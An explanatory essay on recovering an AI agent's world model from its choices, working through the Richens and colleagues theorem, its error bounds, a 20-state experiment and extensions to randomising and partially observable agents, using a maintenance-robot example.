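# Interpreting AI agents through their world models, and what limits it

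## What a world model is and what it could reveal about an agent

In artificial intelligence, a world model is anything that predicts what an action will lead to in a given situation. Psychologists had the idea first. In 1943, Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Engineers now build such predictors into robots and game-playing programs so that the machine can predict the result of an action before taking it. Researchers also use the idea to study finished AI systems. A system that pursues many different goals well must have learned something about how its surroundings work. Anyone who could extract that information might learn what the system treats as true, what it is likely to do next, and why it goes wrong.

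The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, describes computer-vision researchers who use it for video generators and judge them by how the frames look. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial, error and reward, instead judge a world model by whether its predictions help an agent do its task.

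### A robot with two options

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maintenance robot faced with a broken machine. The robot succeeds if it either repairs the machine itself, which takes a fixed series of actions that must each have the right result, or finds an engineer and reports the fault.

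The robot's *environment* is the plant. A *state* is one complete configuration of the plant, including where the robot stands, which bolts are out and where the engineer is. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as turning a bolt or driving down a corridor. Actions do not always succeed, so we describe how the plant works with *transition probabilities*, written P(s'|s,a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. If a rusted bolt comes free nine times in ten when the robot turns it, that transition has probability 0.9.

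A *goal* is a condition that the robot should bring about, often by completing several sub-goals in order. The *policy* is the rule that determines the robot's next action, given its goal and what it has observed. If we tell the same robot to find an engineer instead of doing the repair, it will behave differently under the same policy, because the goal is one of the policy's inputs.

Suppose the repair takes three steps, each with a 0.9 chance of working, and the robot has a 0.8 chance of finding an engineer. It has time to try only one of these, once. The repair succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so a robot that wants the best chance of success goes to look for the engineer. Someone who sees it leave can infer that it rates the engineer as the better option, even if they have never tried the repair themselves. If they also know the 0.8 figure and that the three steps are equally hard,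 they can infer that the robot is acting as if each step works with a probability of at most about 0.93, the cube root of 0.8.

That inference requires the robot to be competent. Richens and colleagues measure competence by a *failure rate* δ, meaning that the agent achieves at least (1 − δ) times the best possible success probability. With δ = 0.1, the robot may choose any option with a success probability of at least 0.72, which includes the repair at 0.729. It could therefore choose either option, and its choice no longer shows which is more likely to succeed.

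So far the robot has seen everything, but real machines have covers that hide their parts. In a *partially observable environment*, the agent sees the true state only through incomplete or noisy observations. For example, the robot hears a whine that could come from a worn bearing or a loose belt. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats this as the general case and defines a policy over the whole history of observations and actions. The history matters because the latest observation may not be enough to determine the state. If the robot tightened the belt a minute ago and still hears the whine, the bearing becomes the more likely cause.

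### Three models of one plant

People use "world model" for at least three things, which can all differ for a single robot. The first is the true dynamics of the plant it operates, meaning the actual transition probabilities. The second is the robot's own representation of those dynamics, whatever form that takes. The third is a simulator of the plant, which an evaluator may build to test the robot before it operates the real one.

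Suppose the bolts in this plant have corroded. The robot learned its trade in a newer plant, and the evaluator wrote the simulator from the manufacturer's manual. The probabilities (again invented) might look like this:

| | Repair succeeds | Robot finds an engineer | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0.50 | 0.80 | engineer |
| Robot's own model | 0.90 | 0.80 | repair |
| Evaluator's simulator | 0.95 | 0.80 | repair |

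In the simulator, the robot chooses the repair, nearly always succeeds, and passes its test. In the plant, it makes the same choice and fails half the time. Roboticists call this kind of mismatch between simulator and reality the sim-to-real gap. An observer in the plant who takes the robot's choice as evidence about the bolts will be wrong about them, even if the observer has correctly inferred what the robot expects.

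Seeing the robot's own model would also help an evaluator work out why it fails. A robot that keeps botching repairs might be pursuing a different goal from the one its owners set, planning badly, or misjudging the odds. An evaluator who found a probability of 0.9 in the robot's model where the true value is 0.5 would have good reason to retrain it on corroded bolts and leave its goal alone. Richens and colleagues think this would be especially useful when an agent knows more about its environment than its supervisors do, because people can hardly audit a plan whose consequences they cannot predict. However, their proof is about recovering the environment's true dynamics, within a margin of error. They recover the agent's own model of those dynamics only by changing an assumption.

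Definitions of a world model differ in how much the model must contain. Richens and colleagues require it to approximate P(s'|s,a) to within a stated error, so that someone could simulate the plant by chaining predictions together. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require less. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network represents the vacuum's position on a simplified floor plan, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. By their standard, the maintenance robot could have a world model if some simple function of the numbers inside its network gave the machine's condition, even if nothing in the network predicted what turning a bolt would do. To keep this from being trivial, they also require that no equally simple function can compute the machine's condition directly from the robot's input.

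### Explicit and implicit models

Some agents contain a part dedicated to prediction. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls these parts *explicit* world models and describes a typical design. An encoder compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, and a running memory combines that list with the action just taken. A dynamics component then uses the memory to sample a likely next list, which a decoder can turn back into a picture. By feeding the predicted list back in place of a real one, along with another action, a robot can simulate a repair before starting it. Because the sampling is random, repeated simulations turn out differently, and the share that end with a working machine estimates the chance of success. The robot can use the same predictor for a new goal, since the bolts behave the same way whatever it is trying to do.

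An observer of this kind of robot knows where to look but may still struggle to interpret what is there, because the compressed numbers need not correspond one to one with anything in the plant. In an extreme case described by Zhu, an encoder turns every input into the same constant, which makes the next list of numbers perfectly predictable even though it carries no information.

Other agents have no such part. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, uses the term *implicit* world modelling for systems that learn to map images and language directly to actions, without separately representing states or dynamics. Zhu's examples of direct policy learning include RT-2 and OpenVLA, which start from networks pretrained on images and text and learn robot control from demonstrations. In a maintenance robot of this sort, whatever it has learned about bolts is spread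 through the policy. The robot might head for the engineer at the right moments without any component that computes 0.729.

The term "implicit model" may describe nothing more than good behaviour, a concern that Li and colleagues partly share. They point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say this program had a model of the game. Richens and colleagues use a test that ignores the mechanism. If the transition probabilities follow from the policy, the policy contains them, so a sufficiently vast table of good choices would pass. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different questions. The test of Richens and colleagues can show what information an agent's behaviour carries. Learning how the agent arrives at its behaviour, and so whether it will cope with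 a machine unlike any it has encountered, requires something closer to what Li and colleagues ask for.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that competent agents needed world models. He criticized Shakey, a robot from the late 1960s, and its successors, which built a two- or three-dimensional model of their surroundings and gave it to a planner that worked from the model alone. These robots were very slow, with much of their computing time spent on perception and model-building, and they depended on static surroundings. One of them, the Stanford CART, failed when shadows moved with the sun. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks concluded that complete internal models were impossible to obtain and "not at all necessary for agents to act in a competent manner". His alternative, described in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), was a set of parallel activity-producing parts,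 each connected to the world through its own perception and action. Robots built this way ran without supervision in ordinary offices.

A Brooks-style maintenance robot might have one part that follows walls, one that backs away from obstacles and one that sounds a buzzer at the sight of a yellow helmet. It would probably find engineers well enough, but it couldn't weigh finding an engineer against making a repair when the odds of either changed. Richens and colleagues' reply to Brooks applies roughly to agents that can do this. They prove that if an agent keeps its failure rate below a fixed bound across enough multi-step goals, its policy approximately determines the transition probabilities. The proof doesn't count against wall-following robots, and Brooks was writing about complete representations and mostly routine activity. He even allowed that an observer can legitimately speak of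 an agent's beliefs and goals when the agent manipulates no symbols, which is close to what people now mean by an implicit model. His view still stands for agents with narrow jobs, but for agents that handle many long goals it stands only as a claim about explicit models.

### Environment, goal and policy

Richens and colleagues present their result as part of a triangle of environment, goal and policy, in which any two help to determine the third.

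*Planning* derives a policy from an environment and a goal. If the odds are 0.729 and 0.8 and either outcome satisfies the goal, the robot should look for the engineer.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an agent's goal from its environment and policy. The goal is usually expressed as a reward function, which scores outcomes with numbers. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning the reward from the dynamics of the system and the behaviour of an expert. If the observer knows the odds and sees a competent robot start on the bolts anyway, the robot must be after more than the chance of success. Perhaps it values a working machine more than an informed engineer.

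*Model recovery*, the remaining direction, infers the environment from the policy and the goal. The observer sets the goal, watches what the agent chooses and infers the odds from that choice, as with the cube root above.

A single observation helps to determine the answer but rarely settles it. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. For this reason, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by characterising the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and Ramachandran and Amir derive a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single reward. An observer can narrow the set of rewards by watching the agent in several environments, and can similarly narrow the set of possible world models by giving the agent several goals. Suppose the robot prefers the repair to the engineer when the repair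 takes two steps, but switches to the engineer when it takes three. If the robot is choosing the better odds each time, the square of the per-step probability is at least 0.8 and its cube is at most 0.8, so the probability lies between about 0.89 and 0.93.

Earlier research had inferred agents' models of their environments from their behavior. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes a method for human users that starts with tasks whose rewards are known. It fits the dynamics the user seems to have in mind, which may differ from the real ones, then uses them to infer what the user wants in new tasks. The method assumes that users act near-optimally given the dynamics they have in mind. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) covers a harder case, in which the observer knows neither the agent's internal model nor its reward, and the agent may hold wrong assumptions about a partially observable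 task. In tests on simulated foraging agents, the method recovered both the model and the reward, though it searched only over a set of task-relevant parameters.

Without some such restriction, an observer estimating both together may be unable to tell which combination of beliefs and goals led to a choice. The robot would start on the bolts if it rated the repair at 0.9 and cared equally about the two outcomes. It would also do so if it rated the repair at 0.5 and valued a working machine twice as much as an informed engineer, which gives 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 against 0.8. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a theoretical paper on attributing goals and beliefs to systems, notes that inverse reinforcement learning is already underspecified and computationally demanding when the environment is given, and that inferring an agent's whole mental state from its policy alone would probably be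 infeasible to compute. Model recovery avoids this ambiguity by having the observer choose the goal, but it assumes that the agent really pursues that goal.

Interpreting the robot through its world model involves three questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next. The first is whether the robot has a model of the plant at all, or only a habit that happens to suit this machine. The second is whether an observer can recover that model. Richens and colleagues concede that an agent may know its environment well and still plan badly, in which case its choices can reflect less than it knows. The third is whether recovering the model is practical. A method that works on paper may need more questions than anyone can put to the robot, a simulator too large to store, or a search through the network that no computer would finish.

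## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

If a competent robot prefers a two-step repair to finding an engineer, but gives up on the repair when it takes three steps, an observer can infer the probability that a single step succeeds to within a few hundredths. Richens and colleagues turned this kind of inference into a general procedure. An observer offers the agent a bet on one transition, gradually changes the terms, and notes the terms at which the agent switches sides. Their main theorem bounds the error in the resulting probability estimate.

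### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite list of states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the current state. The transition probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. Real industrial plants easily break these conditions. Corrosion changes the probabilities, and once a robot has sheared off a bolt, no sequence of actions restores it.

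The agent is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the result to agents that randomise and to environments with hidden states.

Each sub-goal names states or actions that must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can join several sequences of sub-goals with "or", as in the choice between the repair and the engineer. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate must not exceed δ on any goal of depth up to n.

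From the policy of such an agent, an observer can compute an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P = P(s'|s,a), with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound shrinks as the square root of the depth grows, so it halves if the agent can handle goals about four times as deep. An agent with δ = 0.9 reaches only a tenth of the best possible success probability, but handling goals ten times as deep makes up for this. The bound doesn't depend on the agent's training or architecture, and the agent doesn't need to have consistent preferences or maximise anything.

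*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the procedure works by querying an agent that receives its task as an explicit input. An agent that has to work out its task from experience gives the observer no such input to vary. Richens and colleagues call their procedure unsupervised because its only input is the policy, but whoever writes the goals must already have names for the state s, the action a and the next state s'. For example, an observer who doesn't know that the plant has a second valve can't write a goal about it.

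### Finding the switch

Suppose a seized bolt comes free with probability 0.35 each time the robot turns it, and the observer wants to find out this number. The observer gives the robot a task with N = 20 visits to the bolt. On each visit the robot turns the bolt once, and it seizes the bolt again before the next visit. The robot succeeds if it beeps first and then frees the bolt on at most k of the 20 visits, or if it flashes its lamp first and then frees the bolt on more than k. The opening signal is one sub-goal and each visit adds two (turning the bolt, then getting a particular result), so the goal has depth 2N + 1 = 41.

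The robot cannot influence the number of successes. It has to turn the bolt on every visit, and since every state is reachable, it can always get back to the bolt, so travel doesn't reduce its chance of success. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a coin that lands heads 35% of the time. The robot can therefore only bet on the more likely side. Its first action shows which side it has chosen, because once it has beeped, it can no longer win with "more than k". The observer can stop the trial after that action, before the robot has touched the bolt.

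| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Optimal agent backs | Agent with δ = 0.5 backs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | more than 6 | either |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | at most 7 | either |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | at most 8 | at most 8 |

An optimal robot flashes its lamp for every k up to 6 and beeps from 7 onwards. The estimate of P is k*/N, where k* is the smallest k at which the robot chooses "at most k", so here it is 7/20 = 0.35. This is exactly right partly by luck, because an optimal robot would switch at 7 for any P between about 0.33 and 0.38. Richens and colleagues use k*/N to prove the general bound but (k* − ½)/N in their pseudocode, which would give 0.325 here.

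A robot with δ = 0.5 only has to reach half the best possible chance. At k = 6 it may back either side, because 0.417 is more than half of 0.583, and the same is true at k = 7. At k = 5 it must back "more than 5", because 0.245 is less than half of 0.755, and at k = 8 it must back "at most 8" for the same reason. It therefore switches at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate lies between 0.30 and 0.40. The theorem's error bound here is 0.15, three times the largest error that can occur.

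### Where the bound comes from

Let X be the number of successes in N visits. At k* the agent backs "at most k*", so the chance that X ≤ k* is at least (1 − δ) times the chance that X > k*. Since these two chances add up to one, the chance that X ≤ k* is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). One step earlier the agent backed "more than k* − 1", so by the same reasoning the chance that X ≥ k* is also at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For a perfect agent (δ = 0), this bound is 1/2, so k* is the median of X. For δ = 0.5, the bound is 1/3, and k* can differ from the median.

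The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits the drift. It puts the chance that X lies t or more standard deviations above its mean at no more than 1/(1 + t²). If k* lies t standard deviations above the mean, then (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) ≤ 1/(1 + t²), which simplifies to t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The same limit holds below the mean. Since X has mean NP and standard deviation √(NP(1 − P)), dividing by N gives

|k*/N − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) )

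and replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem. With δ = 0, the right-hand side is the standard deviation of the success rate in N direct attempts. An observer who questions a flawless robot about 20 visits therefore gets a guarantee about as tight as the typical error from turning the bolt 20 times.

Longer goals help because they widen the gap between the chances of the two sides of the bet. With 20 visits and k = 6, the chances are 0.417 and 0.583, and a robot with δ = 0.5 can back either side. With 200 visits and k = 60, also 30%, they are about 0.08 and 0.92, and the robot has to back the likelier side. It must now switch sides at a k between 67 and 73, so the estimate lies between 0.335 and 0.365. For nearly optimal agents and very deep goals, Richens and colleagues derive an error of order δ/√n + 1/n, which for a perfect agent is inversely proportional to the depth.

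The proof only uses bets of this kind, so an agent that is competent at them could reveal its environment even if it were incompetent at every other task. But the observer has to know that the agent is competent at these bets. Anyone who tested the robot by letting it carry out the task would watch it turn the bolt 20 times per run, and could count how often the bolt came free without using the procedure. So the procedure is useful mainly when the evidence of competence comes from somewhere else, such as a good record on other long tasks.

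The theorem also implies that if the available experience is not enough to learn P accurately, no agent can learn to keep its failure rate low on deep goals that depend on P. Richens and colleagues conclude that any general long-horizon agent must learn a world model. They add that in domains too complex to model, such agents would have to keep learning as they act.

### Rare events

An absolute error bound can be useless for an unlikely outcome. Suppose the robot's wrench strikes a spark once in every hundred turns. Putting P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0.04 into the bound gives √(0.0198/48), or about 0.02, which is twice the probability of a spark. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would require the robot to be competent at goals with a depth of about 20,600, or about 10,300 visits. These figures are calculated from the bound, not measured.

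The robot's choices at depth 51 are no more informative than the bound suggests. That depth allows 25 visits, and the chance that none produces a spark is 0.99²⁵ = 0.78. An optimal robot therefore chooses "at most k" for every k from 0 upwards, and the estimate k*/N is 0. The robot would make the same choices for any P up to about 0.027, so the observer can't tell a wrench that never sparks from one that sparks once in forty turns.

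If P is exactly 0 or 1, the error bound is zero, because an agent with δ below 1 never backs an impossible outcome. But an observer who gets an estimate of 0 doesn't know whether P is exactly 0, because at this depth and failure rate the bound only rules out values above 0.04.

Richens and colleagues accept that agents that have limited depth or sometimes fail need only a sparse model covering the more common transitions. Whether this matters depends on which transitions are missing. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) cites evidence that most failures in complex tasks come from a few critical steps, where a small error can ruin the run. If one of those steps involves a rare event, a recovered model could be accurate nearly everywhere and still omit the transition the observer most needed to know about.

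The depth of 20,600 applies to this bound and this family of bets, and a different bet would need far less. The observer could offer the robot a choice between one visit with a spark and m visits without any. An optimal robot compares 0.01 with 0.99 to the power m and starts to prefer the single spark at m = 459, in a goal of depth 919. If P were 0.011 instead, it would switch at m = 408. An observer could easily see that difference, because a failure rate of 0.04 would blur the switch by only about four visits either way. But near the switch both options fail about 99 times in 100, so an agent would rarely be rewarded for choosing well. That makes it harder to believe that training has made it competent at such goals.

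### Agents that only look one step ahead

At n = 1 the bound involves a division by zero and guarantees nothing. To rule out a flaw in the proof as the cause, Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem about *myopic* agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, its policy can't be used to bound any transition probability.

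Suppose the robot can either turn a bolt with a wrench or strike it with a hammer, and wants it free at the next step. It only needs to know which works more often, so it would choose the wrench whether the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.06 and 0.05. Observing its choices for more immediate goals wouldn't reveal the probabilities either. Richens and colleagues prove this with an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal for any immediate goal, so a complete record of the agent's choices is consistent with every value of P from 0 to 1.

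That argument also holds when actions aren't exactly tied. A hypothetical plant could behave like the real one 1% of the time, and the rest of the time like a plant in which all actions have the same effects. The better action for each immediate goal would be the same as in the real plant, so the robot would make the same choices. But nearly all of each probability would come from the part where actions make no difference, and the numbers in that part could be anything.

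The bet on the seized bolt avoids this problem because both sides concern the same action. The robot compares the probability of success, P, with the probability of failure, 1 − P, which places P on an absolute scale. Such a bet takes more than one step because the robot has to declare its side before it learns the result.

Even an agent that plans far ahead doesn't reveal enough to recover its world model if it only ever has one objective. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who starts with no knowledge of the environment and then learns the optimal deterministic policy for a single reward. For a very broad class of rewards, the observer gains exactly as many bits of information about the environment as the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about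 46 bits, but the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy leaves them almost entirely undetermined. The theorem of Richens and colleagues avoids this limit by varying the agent's goal.

This result also improves on the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. That theorem was supposed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimises the system's entropy has a deterministic policy. A policy that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic, and it would be odd to call that a model.

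Adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than the new theorem proves necessary. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. An agent that pursues new goals in an unchanging environment does not need all of that model. If a motor's temperature and vibration always change together, the agent can predict both without knowing which affects the other. It would need to know this to predict how adding a cooling fan would change the vibration.

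### The test on 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes, so agents had to navigate to reach a chosen state. Each agent learned from its own run of random actions. The runs lasted between 500 and 10,000 steps, and the researchers trained ten agents for each length. Each agent built an explicit model from its run and used it to plan. The recovery procedure had no access to this model and used only the agent's choices.

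The test used a simpler version of the procedure, which has weaker guarantees. For the seized bolt, the observer first offers the robot a choice between one success and one failure. The robot chooses failure, which shows that P is at most 0.5. The observer then offers 20 failures in a row against k successes in a row, and raises k until the robot prefers the failures. The chance of 20 failures is 0.65²⁰, which lies between 0.35⁸ and 0.35⁹, so an optimal robot switches at k = 9. The observer takes the midpoint, 8.5, and solves P^8.5 = (1 − P)^20, which gives P as about 0.356.

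The average error of the recovered probabilities fell both with more experience and with deeper goals:

| Steps of experience | Error at depth 10 | Error at depth 50 | Error at depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Each action has at most five possible outcomes, so their average probability is at least 0.2. By that standard, an error of 0.155 is poor and an error of 0.031 is fairly good.

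Richens and colleagues also ranked the agents by the greatest depth at which their average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04. The error fell with the inverse square root of this depth, the same rate as in the theorem. They hadn't expected the theorem to apply, because the agents failed some goals completely at every depth and level of training. These failures mean that δ = 1, which makes the bound infinite, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities well on average.

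This is less surprising than it sounds, because a modest error in the model is enough for near-total failure on these goals. Suppose a robot believes the bolt comes free with probability 0.40 when the true probability is 0.35. Given a choice between aiming for 150 successes in a row and 300 failures in a row, it will choose the successes, which are over a trillion times less likely. Its failure rate on that goal is practically 1, although its model is off by only 0.05. The agents in the test planned optimally with the models they had, so their choices were consistent even when wrong, and the procedure could still recover a model close to the truth.

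The n^(−1/2) trend agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of it, because it compares agents with different amounts of training, and their estimates would have improved at about this rate just from having more data. For any one agent, the error barely changes between depth 50 and depth 600. By depth 50, the procedure has probably recovered the agent's model about as finely as it can, and the remaining error is in the model itself. Rough arithmetic supports this. A run of 10,000 steps gives about 100 attempts at each of the 100 combinations of state and action. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes over 100 attempts gives an average error of about 0.03, and the recovered error was 0.031. The procedure therefore seems to add almost no error of its own.

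The experiment shows that recovery can still work when the worst-case assumption fails badly, at least if the agent plans well from a reasonable model. It can't show that agents without an explicit model contain a recoverable one, since every agent tested had an explicit model. None of them planned badly, though real agents do. The environment was also small enough to list all 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, which would be much harder in the poorly understood environments where Richens and colleagues expect recovered models to be most useful. Even with a complete list, the average error can hide a large error in a single critical transition.

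### Agents without an explicit model

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, including Richens, filled one of these gaps in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) by recovering dynamics from *model-free* agents, which learn without building a model of their environment. Their method uses an agent's value estimates instead of its choices. For each goal, these agents estimate how much future reward will follow from taking a given action in a given state. If the estimates are consistent, the value of an action equals the average value of the states it may lead to, weighted by the transition probabilities. An observer who knows the values and rewards can therefore solve for the probabilities.

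Suppose an action can lead to state A, B or C. For one goal, A is worth 1, B is worth 0.5 and C is worth nothing, and the agent values the action at 0.5. The action might always lead to B, or it might lead to A half the time and C half the time. Now take a second goal, for which B is worth 1 and the other states are worth nothing, and suppose the agent again values the action at 0.5. The action must then lead to B half the time, and it follows from the first goal that it leads to A and C a quarter of the time each. Each new goal adds an equation for these probabilities, so recovering them in a random environment generally takes about as many goals as there are states. If every action has a single certain outcome, one goal is usually enough, because the state an action leads to can be read from the action's value.

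With too few goals, several models fit the values equally well, and the recovered model depends on the observer's starting guess. In practice, Letcher and colleagues often needed surprisingly few goals. In three versions of FourRooms, a maze, nearly perfect recovery took one goal when moves were certain, four when wind disturbed them, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, a simulated arm with a continuous range of positions, four goals gave an accurate model. Although the agent had trained only on reaching positions, a policy trained entirely inside the recovered model did nearly as well as possible at reaching chosen speeds. Across their agents, those that performed better yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

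Compared with the 20-state test, this is much better evidence that ordinary training can teach usable dynamics to an agent that has no dedicated model. But the method needs the agent's value estimates, which many agents don't compute and which an outsider who sees only the agent's actions doesn't have. The 20-state test used only choices, but its agents had explicit models. Neither experiment used choices alone to recover a model from an agent that had learned without an explicit one.

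## Weaker agents, hidden states and the number of questions needed

The recovery procedure of Richens and colleagues requires an agent that observes its whole environment and never acts at random. Few real agents fit that description, since learned policies often randomise and most robots see only part of their surroundings. Cifuentes extended the theorem to both cases and showed that much simpler goals are enough for recovery.

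### Agents that randomise

The seized bolt comes free with probability 0.35 at each turn. The robot beeps to bet on at most k successes in 20 visits, and flashes its lamp to bet on more than k. If it tosses a coin and beeps on heads, it picks the winning side half the time, so it wins with probability 0.5 whatever k is. No agent can win with a probability above 1, so the robot's failure rate on these bets never exceeds 0.5. But the coin would land the same way if the bolt came free with probability 0.95, so an observer learns nothing about the bolt from the robot's bets.

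A deterministic robot has to pick one side instead of hedging like this, and if that side is impossible, its failure rate is 1. This is why the original theorem could allow any δ below 1.

Cifuentes proves that an observer can still recover the probabilities from a randomising agent if δ is below one half. Suppose the likelier side of a bet wins with probability F. An agent that picks both sides equally often wins half the time, and one that picks the less likely side more often wins less. The agent has to win at least (1 − δ)F of the time, so once F exceeds 1/(2(1 − δ)), it must pick the likelier side more than half the time.

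With δ = 0.2, that threshold is 0.625. At k = 5, "more than 5" has a chance of 0.755, so the robot has to flash its lamp at least 70% of the time. At k = 8, it has to favour beeping. At k = 6 and k = 7, the likelier side has a chance of 0.583 and 0.601, both below the threshold, so the robot may favour either signal. The estimate is the last k at which the robot doesn't favour "at most k", divided by the number of visits, so it may be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. A deterministic robot with the same failure rate would have to choose the likelier side at every k.

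For N visits, which make a goal of depth 2N + 1, the new bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

The error still falls roughly as 1/√N, but L grows without limit as δ approaches one half. For the bolt with δ = 0.2, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 takes about 240 visits, compared with 114 for a deterministic agent.

The bound also assumes that the observer knows how likely the agent is to choose each action. Many networks output these probabilities, so anyone with access to the network can read them directly. An observer who sees only the actions has to estimate them by repeating each question. Telling a 60:40 split between two actions from an even one takes about 100 repetitions, because the share of each action in 100 tries typically varies by 5 percentage points.

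Cifuentes attributes the limit of one half to the bet being two-sided. This explanation does not settle whether other goals could recover anything from less reliable agents.

### Hidden states

The same bound holds in partially observable environments, even when every state looks the same to the agent.

Suppose someone covers the robot's camera and switches off its other sensors. The robot can still win the bet on the bolt as often as a robot that sees everything, by picking a side and then acting at random. It can reach every state from every other and the goal has no deadline, so random movement will eventually make it turn the bolt 20 times. Each turn works with probability 0.35 whether or not the robot knows it is at the bolt. The only decision that matters is the opening signal, and the robot needs to know P to get that right, though it may never find out that it won.

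Randomness matters here because an agent that can't tell which state it is in can't choose its action to suit that state. Cifuentes gives an example with two states that look identical but require different actions to reach the goal. A deterministic agent without memory takes the same action in both and never reaches the goal, while an agent that acts at random is certain to reach it eventually.

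The result depends on whether the goals refer to the true state of the plant or to the robot's observations. "Free the bolt on at most 7 of 20 visits" refers to the true state, which the blind robot can't check. If the goals referred to observations instead, a robot that always observed the same thing could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities, and no observer could recover them from its policy. The maintenance robot is a milder case when its goal is to stop a whine. It has to predict which actions stop the whine, but it may not need to know whether they fix the bearing or the belt. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer can recover from goals of this kind.

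A penalty for slowness might also break the theorem, though Cifuentes doesn't prove that it does. Acting at random is optimal only when slowness isn't penalized. With a penalty, the switch would also depend on travel times. If the robot gets back to the bolt faster after freeing it than after failing, runs with many successes finish sooner, which makes "more than k" more attractive at the same value of P.

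These conditions make the theorem a weak guide to real robots, whose owners mostly set deadlines and judge results by what someone can see. The theorem also doesn't explain how a blind robot could learn P. It might learn P from feedback during training about which bets it had won.

### Goals with two alternatives

The theorem's goal language has no way to express a count, so "at most 7 of 20 visits" must be written as a list of every sequence of 20 results with at most seven successes, joined by "or". The two sides of the bet together list all 2²⁰ sequences (about a million). The original theorem assumes the agent is competent at every goal up to a given depth, which includes every possible list of such sequences. There are 2 to the power of 2²⁰ of those lists, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

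Cifuentes uses goals that join only two sequences. These are the bets that Richens and colleagues used in their 20-state test, which set r successes in a row against s failures in a row. A million sequences form about 550 billion pairs, so the agent must still be good at many goals, but the proof uses only a number of them proportional to the number of visits.

Write p for the transition probability. The chance of r successes in a row is p^r, and the chance of s failures is (1 − p)^s. An optimal agent aims for the successes if p^r is the larger number. Taking logarithms and dividing by s ln p, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

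r/s ≤ ln(1 − p) / ln p

The right-hand side rises steadily from 0 to 1 as p rises from 0 to one half, so its value determines p. (The observer can tell with a single question whether p is above one half and, if it is, swaps successes and failures.) The observer sets s = n and raises r until the agent's choice changes, which confines the ratio to an interval of width 1/n.

For the bolt, the ratio is ln 0.65 / ln 0.35 = 0.410. With n = 20, the switch at 9 successes puts the ratio between 0.40 and 0.45, so p is between 0.346 and 0.365. The counting bet, with the same 20 visits, only narrowed p to between about 0.33 and 0.38.

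Converting the ratio to p is less precise when p is small, because the ratio then changes more slowly with p. This adds a logarithmic factor to the error bound, so the error for an optimal agent is at most 2 ln(n + 1)/n. If the agent prefers n failures even to a single success, the observer estimates p as 0. At n = 20, this happens for any p up to about 0.106.

An error of order log n / n eventually becomes smaller than one of order 1/√n, but for the bolt the new guarantee becomes the better one only at about 800 visits. At 20 visits it is 0.30, compared with 0.11 for the counting bet. In practice the method can do much better than its guarantee, as the interval from 0.346 to 0.365 shows.

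These bets are precise because each extra success required multiplies the chance of winning by p. In the bolt bet, requiring one more success in a row cuts the chance of winning that side to about a third, so a failure rate of 0.2 moves the point where the agent switches sides by only about a fifth of a step. The proof covers imperfect agents that are deterministic and have δ below one half, and for them it uses goals about three times as deep. Cifuentes thinks the method probably works for any δ.

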